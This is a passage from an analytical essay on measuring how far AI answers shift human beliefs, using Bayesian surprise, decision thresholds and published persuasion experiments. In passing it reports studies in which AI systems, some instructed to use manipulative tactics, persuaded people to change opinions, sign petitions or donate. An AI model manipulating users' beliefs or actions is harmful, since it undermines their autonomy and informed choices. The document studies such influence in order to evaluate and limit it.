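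Adding the descriptions of age, education and personality made no consistent difference to a model's predictions when the model already had the initial opinion. An evaluator who uses a model in place of readers would therefore do better to ask a sample of real readers what they believe beforehand than to write detailed descriptions of imaginary ones.

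## What does the measure show when people do not update by Bayes' rule?

When the AI replies "unsafe", an engineer who starts at 10% and follows Bayes' rule moves to 50%. People often end up somewhere else. One engineer might reason that an AI with 90% accuracy has a 90% chance of being right this time, and jump to 90%, ignoring the base rate of one unsafe bridge in ten. Another might be slow to change her mind and stop at 20%.

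We need three separate quantities to describe these cases. The change that occurred is the Bayesian surprise calculated from the engineer's actual posterior. The warranted change is the same calculation with the posterior from Bayes' rule, and is 0.74 bits for every engineer in this example. The gap is the KL divergence of the warranted posterior from the actual one, which is the extra surprisal that an engineer with the wrong belief can expect at the inspection.

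| Engineer | Posterior | Change that occurred (bits) | Gap (bits) | Gain in accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reply | 10% | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Underreacts | 20% | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Follows Bayes' rule | 50% | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Ignores the base rate | 90% | 2.54 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Distrusts the AI and moves the other way | 2% | 0.07 | 1.84 | −1.10 |

The last column is the warranted change minus the gap. With $q$ for the prior, $w$ for the warranted posterior and $p$ for the actual one,

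$$\sum_h w(h)\log_2\frac{p(h)}{q(h)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\,\|\,q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\,\|\,p)$$

The left-hand side is Duersch and Catanach's signed score, with the warranted posterior as the view. By this score, the engineer who ignored the base rate gained nothing on average, although her belief changed the most in the table. She ended as far above the warranted 50% as the engineer who ignored the reply ended below it. The engineers who ended at 20% and 2% have almost the same Bayesian surprise, although one moved towards the warranted belief and the other away from it.

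### Error or a different opinion of the AI?

The jump to 90% scores 2.54 bits, but the reply's surprisal was 2.47 bits. A Bayesian's surprise can never exceed the surprisal, so the engineer cannot have followed Bayes' rule if she really gave the reply a probability of 18% beforehand.

Her move from 10% to 90% does not by itself show whether she followed Bayes' rule, because a Bayesian who believed that the AI was right 98.8% of the time would make the same move. That Bayesian would have expected fewer false alarms and given the reply "unsafe" a probability of only 11%. Its surprisal for her would be 3.19 bits, so a Bayesian surprise of 2.54 bits would be within the limit. To tell the two engineers apart, an evaluator has to ask how probable each reply seemed before it arrived. Even then, the limit detects only large overreactions. It does not detect the engineer who stops at 20%, whose Bayesian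 surprise is far below it.

Different errors can also produce the same posterior. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe four common errors by adding two exponents to the odds form of Bayes' rule:

$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{prior odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}$$

For a Bayesian, both exponents equal 1. Someone who neglects base rates has $\alpha$ below 1, and someone who clings to earlier opinions has $\alpha$ above 1. Someone who overreacts to new evidence has $\beta$ above 1, and someone who underreacts has $\beta$ below 1. The engineer who stopped at 20% has a $\beta$ of about 0.37.

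An engineer who ignores the base rate ($\alpha = 0$) and one who overreacts to the answer ($\beta = 2$) both move to 90% if the answer is "unsafe". If it is "safe", the first stays at 10% and the second falls to 0.14%. Augenblick and Rabin explain that, over a long series of answers, both change their minds more than a Bayesian would, but base-rate neglect leaves people too uncertain, while overreaction leaves them too sure.

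### A test that needs no likelihoods

Outside the laboratory, nobody usually knows the likelihoods, so nobody can calculate the warranted change. Augenblick and Rabin found a way to test for Bayesian updating using only the beliefs themselves. Their test uses the equality that makes squared change a valid measure. If movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty is the variance $p(1-p)$, **a Bayesian's expected movement equals her expected fall in uncertainty, whatever evidence she receives.**

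In one example, a person watches two fair coins land, one after the other, and reports the probability that both will be heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16.

| Coins | Beliefs | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty. The average total Bayesian surprise and the initial entropy are both 0.81 bits.

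When a belief goes from $p$ to $p'$, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

$$(p'-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\big] = (2p-1)(p-p')$$

For a Bayesian, the squared change in belief minus the reduction in uncertainty averages to zero, because her posteriors average to her prior. Uncertainty here is p(1 − p), where p is the probability she assigns. If the average is positive, a person's beliefs are moving more than her uncertainty is falling, and they are drifting predictably towards 50%.

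When an inspection follows the AI's reply about the bridge, a Bayesian engineer's movement averages 0.09. If she ignores the base rate, it averages 0.205, and if she underreacts as in the table ($\beta$ = 0.37), it averages 0.076.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteer forecasters made about 291 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. **The forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell.** This seems to be a personal trait, because people with excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have it in the second half. Careless reporting is an unlikely explanation, since the random errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%. But the researchers' theory assumes that people start with accurate probabilities, and a forecaster who starts out overconfident can show excess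 movement even if she updates perfectly afterwards. The organisers paid forecasters for taking part and not for accuracy, which may also have affected the result.

Someone who ignores every answer from the AI passes the test, because her beliefs are the same as those of a Bayesian who never received the answers. The test also misses any error in a step that starts at 50%, where $2p-1$ is zero. It requires a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take more than 30 resolved questions like the one about the bridge. The test can therefore show that a group of users updates badly, but not that one particular answer misled someone.

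### Weak and strong evidence

Whether people overreact or underreact to evidence depends partly on its strength. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) describes an experiment in which 500 people were told that a computer had picked a green or a purple deck of cards with equal probability. They saw a card from the deck and reported the probability of each colour. The researchers varied how much the decks differed, so that a card could be almost useless or identify the deck with about 95% accuracy.

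People overreacted to cards that were less than about 64% accurate and underreacted to more accurate ones. They treated the weakest cards as if they were about twice as strong as they were. For small changes in belief, Bayesian surprise is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so doubling a card's perceived strength quadruples the surprise. According to the fitted curve, the average participant who should have moved from 50% to 90% would have stopped at about 83%, which scores 0.35 bits instead of 0.53.

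If the engineer misjudged the AI's reply in the same way, her belief would rise from 10% to about 36% instead of 50%, and the Bayesian surprise would be 0.34 bits instead of 0.74. But the participants all started at 50%, so the experiment doesn't show how this error combines with neglect of the base rate.

Augenblick and colleagues also studied sports betting and stock options, using the movement test because nobody knows the true likelihoods in those markets. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and daily news was weak evidence, and too little shortly before the outcome. Prices are not individual beliefs, but the pattern matches the experiment. For AI answers, it suggests that a long series of slightly informative replies could change people's beliefs more than it should, and that one decisive reply could change them less than it should.

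How people depart from Bayes' rule also depends on the question they answer. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) found that people given the same information underreacted when they inferred an underlying state but overreacted when they revised forecasts of future outcomes. A real engineer could therefore break the rule that beliefs about a consequence change no more than beliefs about its cause. If she raised her probability that the bridge is unsafe from 10% to 20%, and her probability of a collapse this year from 0.2% to 5%, the scores would be 0.06 bits for the cause and 0.16 bits for the consequence.

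### When nobody knows how reliable the AI is

Most people who use an AI system don't know how often it is right. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied this situation with 377 people in the United States. Each participant looked at 160 photographs of faces and reported the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise that probability. The researchers told half of the participants nothing about the AI. They told the others that it was right about 76% of the time, correctly identifying 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21.

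People didn't change their belief in 78.6% of cases. They rarely changed it when the AI agreed with a confident judgement. But when they had put the probability of "Over 21" at 10% or less and the AI displayed "More likely Over 21", their average belief rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When they started just below 50%, the same message raised it by only 8 percentage points.

For comparison, one can use the AI's actual accuracy to calculate the warranted change in belief. At that accuracy, the "Over 21" message is 2.75 times as probable for people over 21 as for people under 21. The second row uses 45% as a typical belief just below 50%.

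| Prior | Average posterior | Posterior by Bayes' rule | Change that occurred (bits) | Warranted change (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 31.8% | 6.6% | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 45% | 53% | 69% | 0.02 | 0.17 |

A message with a likelihood ratio of 2.75 can't change a Bayesian's belief by more than 0.18 bits, whatever her prior. The average change from a prior of 2.5% is more than four times that limit, while the change from a prior of 45% is only about a tenth of what it should have been under Bayes' rule.

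These calculations assume that, given the true age of the person shown, the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's. If both tend to misjudge the same faces, the AI's agreement is weaker evidence. Kovach and colleagues point out that without this assumption there is no unique Bayesian benchmark. For any move between two probabilities strictly between 0% and 100%, some set of likelihoods would justify it. We can still measure how much a belief changed, but how much it should have changed depends on what we assume.

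Bayes' rule still makes one prediction even then, that a person whose belief is exactly 0% or 100% will never change it. Kovach and colleagues argue that the large moves away from extreme beliefs conflict with this prediction. This is weaker evidence than the size of the moves, because people who set a slider to 0% may not be completely certain. They themselves treated 0% as 0.5% when they fitted a generalised version of Bayes' rule. This choice greatly affects Bayesian surprise, since a move to 31.8% scores 1.5 bits from 0.5%, 2.3 bits from 0.1%, and infinity from 0%.

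The large moves may have been reasonable. The participants' first judgements were right 62% of the time, against 76% for the AI. Many people who reported 2.5% were therefore overconfident, and they had reason to doubt their judgement when the AI contradicted them. Participants' accuracy rose to 66% after they saw the AI's recommendations.

Kovach and colleagues found that a different rule accounted for 91% of the predictable variation in average beliefs, compared with 42% for a generalised version of Bayes' rule. Under the better-fitting rule, people read "More likely Over 21" as a claim that the probability is at least 50%. Anyone who already agrees keeps their belief, and anyone who disagrees moves part of the way to 50%. This rule doesn't use likelihoods, which explains why information about the AI's accuracy made almost no difference.

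People can also be slow to learn how reliable an AI is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who saw an AI succeed or fail revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Someone who initially trusts an unreliable system too much would therefore overreact to its answers for longer than someone who updates by Bayes' rule.

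### Detail and tone

In their slider experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the detail and tone of each answer to test whether presentation affects beliefs. Short versions contained one fact and one source, and detailed versions contained at least two of each, plus statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or assertive ("undoubtedly"). Each participant rated 24 claims.

| Tone | Average shift towards the AI's position (points) | Responses that moved against the AI |
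|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 22.7% |
| Neutral | 15.6 | 17.6% |
| Assertive | 13.2 | 17.5% |

More detail increased the shift by an estimated 3.7 points and multiplied the odds of switching sides by about 2.4. A neutral tone roughly doubled those odds compared with a hedged one, while an assertive tone had no clear effect on them.

Extra facts and sources are evidence, so a larger response to detailed answers may be warranted. Tone is harder to judge, because Wu and colleagues varied it without changing the content. In the fact-checking task the AI was always correct, so hedging was unrelated to accuracy. But the participants didn't know that, and in ordinary conversation people who hedge are often less sure of their facts. A smaller response to a hedged answer can therefore be warranted given the reader's own likelihoods, even if it isn't given the true ones. An evaluator who calls a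 change an error has to state which likelihoods they are using.

In 19.3% of responses, people moved against the AI's position, partly because some had misread it. Participants misidentified the AI's position in 9.8% of responses. They moved against its actual position in about 75% of those responses, compared with 13% of the rest. The overall share falls to 12.2% when movement is measured against the position participants thought the AI had taken. Some of the remaining participants may have found the argument so weak that they treated it as evidence against the claim, which a Bayesian could also do.

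Bayesian surprise would count all of these changes in belief as influence. If the AI supports a claim and a reader's belief in it falls from 30% to 20%, the score is 0.037 bits, slightly more than the 0.033 bits for a rise from 30% to 40%. A study of persuasion therefore needs to report both the direction and the size of each change.

Strong initial beliefs shifted less in this experiment, whereas Kovach and colleagues found the largest shifts among confident people the AI contradicted. The tasks differed in many ways, and a guess about a stranger's age is probably easier to abandon than an opinion on a controversial subject. Neither result gives a general rule for how confident people respond to AI answers.

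### Possibilities the recipient had never considered

Sometimes an answer changes which possibilities a person considers. Suppose the engineer has considered only two, that the bridge is safe (90%) and that wear has made it unsafe (10%). The AI replies that the bridge's bolts may be made of an alloy that turns brittle in cold weather. She now gives this new possibility a probability of 20%.

Bayes' rule can't add a new possibility to a person's list, because it only redistributes probability among the possibilities already there. The new possibility has no prior probability, so the KL divergence is undefined, or infinite if we set that prior to zero.

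Economists have proposed reverse Bayesianism for such cases, a rule that *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) attributes to Karni and Vierø. Under this rule, when someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. The engineer thought "safe" nine times as likely as "unsafe through wear", so she should now give them 72% and 8%. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so it specifies only part of a warranted change in belief. It also seems wrong when the new idea casts doubt on old evidence, for example if the engineer realises that the last inspection didn't cover the bolts.

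If she follows the rule, the two old possibilities keep their relative probabilities, so **the answer's Bayesian surprise is zero when calculated over those two alone, but it is infinite over the extended list.** Other measures remain finite there, with a total variation of 20 points and a KL divergence of 0.32 bits when the prior comes first.

One remedy is to include an entry for "something I haven't thought of" from the start. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) discusses formal theories in which people hold beliefs about becoming aware of new things. But the score then depends heavily on a number few people could report accurately. If the engineer had reserved 1% for unknown dangers, the move to 20% would score 0.62 bits, compared with 1.27 bits if she had reserved 0.1%. Reporting new possibilities separately, with the probability the recipient now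 gives each one, seems more informative.

### What survives without Bayes' rule

A defender of the measure can reply that non-Bayesian updating doesn't affect the calculation, because the KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities regardless of how the recipient got from one to the other. The engineer who jumped to 90% did change her beliefs by 2.54 bits, and a safety evaluator would want to know about that change because it was unwarranted.

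This reply is correct, but it weakens the case for choosing the KL divergence over other measures. Frankel and Kamenica's argument requires the expected total to be the same whatever order the news arrives in, which holds only for Bayesians. The interpretation in terms of accuracy also becomes purely subjective. The engineer at 90% expects her new belief to be 2.54 bits more accurate than her old one, but under the warranted probabilities the expected gain is zero. If she placed Kelly's bets using her new belief, her money would not grow in the long run.

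| Result | Does it hold for recipients who don't follow Bayes' rule? |
|---|---|
| The score is never negative, and is zero only if beliefs stay the same | Yes |
| Adding details to the hypothesis space never lowers the score | Yes |
| Scores for independent subjects add up | Yes, if the recipient treats the subjects as independent before and after |
| The score is the expected gain in accuracy | Only in the recipient's own opinion |
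| Bayesian surprise never exceeds surprisal | No |
| Average Bayesian surprise equals mutual information | No |
| An *n*-bit channel changes beliefs by at most *n* bits on average | No |
| The likelihood ratio limits the change for every prior | No |

Some results follow from the formula alone and hold however people update, but others require the recipient to update by Bayes' rule. For example, a Bayesian recipient's average change in belief equals the mutual information, which is 0.21 bits here. The engineer who ignores the base rate changes her belief by 2.54 bits after "unsafe" and not at all after "safe", so her average is 0.46 bits, more than twice the mutual information.

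The failure of the channel limit matters most for safety. Suppose the dam operator, who thinks the dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, panics at any message from the monitoring system and jumps to 50% whether it sends 1 or 0. Each message changes the operator's beliefs by about 4 bits, so the average change is also about 4 bits, even though the channel carries at most one. Restricting an Oracle to two answers still limits what it can send, however irrational the reader is, but it doesn't limit how strongly the reader reacts to either answer.

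## Can an answer change beliefs without changing what anyone does?

Suppose an engineer follows Bayes' rule exactly, so the reply "unsafe" raises her probability that a bridge is unsafe from 10% to 50%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.74 bits. Her next action depends on her decision threshold, the probability at which she switches from one action to another. She closes the bridge if her threshold is 30%, but if it is 60% she leaves the bridge open, as she would have done without the reply.

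The threshold depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. If closing a safe bridge costs 3 million dollars, leaving an unsafe one open costs 7 million, and a correct decision costs nothing, the threshold is 30%. At that risk, closing the bridge costs 2.1 million on average (70% of 3 million), and so does leaving it open (30% of 7 million). Above 30%, closing is cheaper. In general, the threshold is the cost of a needless closure divided by the sum of the two costs. It would be 60% if a needless closure cost 6 million and an unsafe bridge left open cost 4 million.

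### What crossing a threshold is worth

Frankel and Kamenica give a formula for the value of news to someone who has only two actions to choose from. Write $q$ for the prior, $p$ for the posterior and $r$ for the threshold, and measure money in units of the two costs added together. The value of the news is then

$$v = \begin{cases} |p - r| & \text{if } r \text{ lies between } q \text{ and } p \\ 0 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

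In these units, closing the bridge instead of leaving it open saves $1-r$ if the bridge is unsafe and loses $r$ if it is safe. If an engineer now believes the bridge is unsafe with probability $p$, her expected saving from closing it is $p(1-r) - (1-p)r = p - r$. If the news has raised her belief past the threshold, she closes the bridge and gains this expected saving. If her belief has not crossed the threshold, she does what she would have done anyway, and the news is worth nothing to her.

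The table applies the formula to five changes in belief. The two costs add up to 10 million dollars in every row.

| Threshold | Change in belief | Bayesian surprise (bits) | Does she change her action? | Value to her (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% to 50% | 0.74 | Yes | 2 million |
| 60% | 10% to 50% | 0.74 | No | 0 |
| 50% | 49% to 90% | 0.55 | Yes | 4 million |
| 50% | 51% to 90% | 0.51 | No | 0 |
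| 30% | 29.9% to 30.1% | 0.00001 | Yes | 10,000 |

The third and fourth rows are Frankel and Kamenica's comparison. The two changes in belief are almost the same size, but someone who starts at 51% has already chosen the action that suits a belief of 90%. In the last row, the engineer closes the bridge after a change in belief too small for any survey to detect. The change is worth little to her because at 29.9% she was almost indifferent between the two actions.

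Bayesian surprise is related to these values even though it ignores the threshold. For a yes-or-no question, it is a weighted total of the value of the news over every possible threshold:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_q^p \frac{p - r}{r(1-r)\ln 2}\,dr$$

The numerator is the value of the news to someone with threshold $r$, and the denominator sets the weight. A threshold of 1% gets about 25 times as much weight as one of 50%. Such low thresholds are typical of decisions about disasters, where a missed warning does far more harm than a false alarm. If the weights were equal, the total would be proportional to the squared change in probability.

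If people's thresholds for acting are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, total variation equals the share of them whose action an answer would change. Suppose the reply "unsafe" moved many engineers from 10% to 50%. Those with thresholds between 10% and 50% would change their action, and they make up 40% of the group, which matches the total variation of 40 points. Measures of belief change are therefore most useful to an evaluator who doesn't know which decisions a belief will affect, since one who knows the decision and the threshold can calculate the answer's value directly.

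The problem remains even if we restrict the hypothesis space to facts that matter for the decision. *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information* (Weinberger, 2024) proposes measuring a message's relevance to a decision by the KL divergence over the variable that informs that decision. This is an improvement because it would exclude the report number from the engineer's score. But the bridge's safety informs her decision at either threshold, 30% or 60%, so the score is 0.74 bits in both cases.

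Skyrms scores a signal's information about the receiver's act separately from its information about the state of the world, and the score for acts distinguishes the two cases. Suppose an observer knows that the engineer's threshold is 30% and shares her other beliefs. Before the reply, the observer gives an 18% chance that she will close the bridge, because that is the chance of an alarm. After the alarm the chance is 100%, so the reply provides 2.47 bits about her action. With a threshold of 60%, it provides no information about her action, though it still provides 0.74 bits about the bridge. A signal can also provide more information about acts than about the world. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) describes birds that give false alarm calls to scatter the flock and eat the food themselves. In some species most alarm calls are false, so a call provides little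 information about predators but a lot about what the flock will do. Skyrms points out that both kinds of information can be at their maximum when the receiver always does the wrong thing, so a high score for acts doesn't mean that the acts are right.

### A limit on the recipient's own gain

Bayesian surprise limits the value of an answer but doesn't determine it. Let $R$ be the difference between the recipient's best and worst possible payoffs, and let $T$ be the total variation distance between her prior and posterior.

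Replacing the prior with the posterior changes the expected payoff of any action by at most $RT$, because only a share $T$ of the probability moves, and each unit moved changes the payoff by at most $R$. Under her prior, the new action was no better than the old one. The update can raise the new action's expected payoff by at most $RT$ and lower the old one's by at most $RT$, so the new action is now better by at most $2RT$.

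Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that $T$ is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence in natural units (nats). One bit is about 0.693 nats. Substituting this for $T$ gives

$$\text{expected gain} \le 2RT \le R\sqrt{2D}$$

For the engineer with the 30% threshold, $R$ is 7 million dollars. When her belief moves from 29.9% to 30.1%, the limit on her gain is about 31,000 dollars, and she actually gains 10,000. For the reply "unsafe", the limit is slightly more than 7 million, which is uninformative because no one can gain more than $R$. The formula stops being informative once the change in belief reaches 0.5 nats, or about 0.72 bits.

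The square root also makes the limit fall slowly as belief changes get smaller. An answer with a Bayesian surprise of 0.01 bits could still be worth up to 12% of the payoff range, and one with 0.0001 bits up to 1.2%.

The limit holds for any prior and posterior, whether or not they are related by Bayes' rule, as long as the recipient chooses the best action by her own probabilities. But **it limits only what she expects to gain, judged by her own beliefs and values.** If the bridge is actually safe, the move to 30.1% leads her to waste 3 million dollars, about a hundred times the limit.

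The effects on other people can be even larger. A consultant whose fee barely depends on her advice has a payoff range close to zero, so no answer can be worth much to her. But if a tiny change in her belief leads her to recommend closing the bridge, a town may lose its only route to a hospital.

Small changes in belief can also have a large combined effect when many people receive the same answer. If a million savers each put the risk of their bank failing at 29.9% and will withdraw their money if it passes 30%, an answer that raises every estimate to 30.1% causes a run on the bank. The Bayesian surprise is about 0.000014 bits for each saver and 14 bits in total, less than the 20 bits for one dam operator who learns of a failure they had given a one-in-a-million chance. A safeguard that limits belief change has to account for cases like this.

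### Experiments that measured both

These examples show that beliefs can change without a change in what people do, but not how often this happens. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both beliefs and actions, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the UK. In a text conversation of about seven minutes, an AI system tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty or facial recognition. Participants rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation, and could then sign it with their name and email address. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling, and had the same chance to sign.

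The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also increased support for the petitions, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 conditions, which combined five AI models with three types of conversation. In the second it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, and neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

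These correlations are imprecise because there are so few conditions. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderate link could exist. The results for particular strategies are more persuasive. Giving people facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments added 20.6.

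Each data point in these correlations is a group of several hundred people or more, so **the results don't show that an individual's change of attitude is unrelated to what that individual does.** Even if the people whose support rose most in each group were also the most likely to sign, the group averages could be unrelated, because some strategies may have been better than others at getting existing supporters to act. The results do show that a researcher who compares AI systems or prompts only by how much they change attitudes may rank their effects on behaviour wrongly.

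Another analysis in the study comes closer to the individual level by separating people who already supported the petition from those who did not. The AI changed attitudes mainly among non-supporters and increased signing mainly among supporters, so many of the extra signatures seem to have come from people whose attitudes changed little. According to the researchers' checks, this was not just because supporters were already near the top of the scale. The analysis was exploratory, though, and its ratings can't be converted into bits of Bayesian surprise, because support for a petition is not a probability and mixes beliefs about the facts with views about what matters.

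The link between belief and behaviour also depends on the topic. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read cards that favoured one side. They could then make one commitment that was free and another that used part of their bonus. The table shows where the AI had a significantly larger effect than the cards.

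| Subject | Opinions | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an investment | Yes | No (consulting an adviser) | Yes (investing the bonus) |
| Public policy | Yes | Yes (signing a petition) | No (donating) |
| Choosing a food supplement | Partly | No (consulting an adviser) | No (paying for a trial) |

For supplements, the AI reversed more opinions than the cards did, but only when it was instructed to use manipulative tactics. Those reversals did not lead to more purchases or consultations.

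This may be because the opinion and the action in the health task were about different questions. In the investment task, participants decided how to divide money between two funds and then whether to stake their bonus on that division. In the health task, they said which of two supplements they preferred, which doesn't settle whether either is worth buying. But the cards were also unusually effective in the health task, so the absence of a difference shows only that the AI did no better than the cards, not that changes of opinion had no effect on behaviour.

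*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reported experiments that compared AI systems with professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. In the first experiment, which measured attitudes, 19 canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers argued for positions on UK policy. They shifted people's agreement by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral conversation, and AI shifted it by 5.9 points more.

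In the second experiment, participants talked with an AI or a canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had spent several years raising money for. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

AI was therefore better than these professionals at changing both attitudes and behaviour, but this doesn't show that changes in attitude cause changes in behaviour. The two experiments covered different subjects, and the researchers told the AI to provide information about the issue in the policy conversations but to explain what a gift would achieve in the donation experiment. The donation experiment did not measure whether people's beliefs about the charity changed, so we can't tell how many of the extra pence came from new beliefs and how many from a more effective request.

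### Can an idle belief matter later?

A defender of the measure can reply that a belief with no immediate effect may still guide a later choice. In the example of the two independent bridge alarms, the first raises the engineer's belief to 50%, below her 60% threshold, so she does nothing. The second raises it to 90%, and she closes the bridge. By Frankel and Kamenica's formula, the first alarm is worth nothing and the second is worth 3 million dollars. But without the first alarm, the second would have raised her belief only to 50%, and she would have left the bridge open. Frankel and Kamenica warn that their formula values a piece of news in isolation, and that other information can make it worth more or less.

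One belief can also affect several decisions with different thresholds. The engineer who leaves the bridge open at 50% might ban heavy lorries above 20% and order an inspection above 5%. Researchers who recorded only closures would conclude that the reply had no effect, even though it had led her to ban heavy lorries.

She might also pass her belief on. If she tells a colleague with a 30% threshold that the risk is 50%, and he trusts her, he closes the bridge. Sharing beliefs this way can also magnify errors. A colleague who has already heard the same AI's reply might treat her opinion as independent evidence and go from 50% to 90%, although they both have the same information.

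These are good reasons to measure beliefs as well as actions. But almost any belief might matter to someone eventually, so the possibility of later use doesn't show that an answer had an important effect. An evaluator has a much stronger case if they can name a decision the belief would affect, or a person who would act on it.

The belief also has to last until someone uses it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among those who had discussed policy 5 to 10 months earlier, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, not distinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

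Most of the change in attitudes had therefore disappeared and could not guide a later choice, while the money from the first round had already been given. But a single conversation with a stranger about national policy may be unusually easy to forget. An engineer who sees the bridge every day has more reason to remember that it might be unsafe.

When the recipient is an AI agent, researchers can put a belief in its instructions and observe what it does next. In one test in *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), the researchers told an agent that it believed a claim, disbelieved it or was neutral, just before giving it a task that involved searching the web. They ran each version 250 times. Agents told they believed the claim averaged 5.9 web actions, compared with 7.3 in each of the other two groups. The believing agents also made fewer searches and visited fewer pages.

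A belief that an agent holds before a task can therefore affect how it does the task, even if its final report doesn't mention the belief. But the belief was still in the agent's instructions while it worked, so the test is weak evidence about beliefs that a person has to remember for months.

### Behaviour that changes without belief

Suppose the engineer already believes that the risk is 50%, has a threshold of 30%, and decided last week to close the bridge today, but got busy and forgot. If an AI assistant tells her "You planned to close the bridge today", she closes it. Her belief about the bridge stays at 50%, so the message has a Bayesian surprise of zero but a large effect.

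Adding her own plans to the hypothesis space would give the message a positive score if she had forgotten the decision, because the message would then change her beliefs. But reminders also work on people who would have described their plan correctly if asked. For them, a reminder changes what they are thinking about, which no list of possibilities captures.

Requests can work in a similar way. In the petition experiments, helping supporters plan how they would act produced more signatures than facts did, though it gave them little information about child poverty or facial recognition. A request does provide some information, such as that somebody wants a signature and that signing is easy. A broad enough hypothesis space would include those facts, but the score would still not distinguish a request someone acts on from one they understand equally well and ignore.

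Research on behaviour more generally suggests that beliefs often change without changing what people do. Albarracin (2025), in *Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors*, used earlier meta-analyses to compare 16 things that programmes try to change in order to influence behaviour. Programmes aimed at knowledge, beliefs or general attitudes had the least effect on behaviour, while those that made an action easier to take, provided social support or built habits had the most. This doesn't prove that beliefs have little influence, because some of the programmes may have failed to change beliefs, and the programmes dealt with different kinds of behaviour.

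Experiments on climate change suggest that beliefs and actions can change separately. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that telling people their carbon footprint did not lead them to act, although it presumably changed many people's beliefs about their footprint. In *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, a message that presented climate action as a joint effort reduced tree planting without significantly increasing belief in climate change.

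*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* describes an experiment with 51,224 people in 60 countries. The experiment measured belief by participants' agreement with four statements, but to have trees planted, participants had to volunteer for a tedious task, searching for particular combinations of numbers. Someone can be certain that climate change is a threat and still not want to spend ten minutes on such a task.

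An answer can also change the engineer's threshold for closing the bridge instead of her belief about the risk. Suppose she puts the risk at 50% and leaves the bridge open because a needless closure would cost 6 million dollars and an unsafe bridge left open would cost 4 million. The AI tells her that a second bridge has opened nearby, which cuts the cost of a needless closure to 2 million. Her threshold falls from 60% to 33%, and she closes the bridge. Bayesian surprise would register this answer if the hypothesis space included the state of the road network. Suppose instead that a needless closure still costs 6 million, but the AI persuades her to care more about the people who would be hurt, so she counts an unsafe bridge left open as a loss of 12 million. Her threshold again falls to 33% and she closes the bridge, but none of her probabilities has changed, so Bayesian surprise is zero.

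## How could the measure be applied to an AI system's answers, and what would go wrong?

Evaluators could use Bayesian surprise to audit an AI system's answers after people have read them. Developers could use it to limit how far each answer may change a user's beliefs, or to reward the system during training for answers that change beliefs a lot. Researchers already run studies similar to these audits. Limits and rewards cause more problems because they affect which answers the system gives.

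### Audits and their baselines

For an audit, the developer or an outside evaluator has to recruit a sample of users and ask for their beliefs before and after an answer. They also have to choose a baseline belief to compare the final one with. Suppose the AI replies "unsafe" and adds a vivid account of a collapse in another country, which is no evidence about this bridge. The plain reply would have raised the engineer's belief that the bridge is unsafe from 10% to 50%, but the vivid one raises it to 80%.

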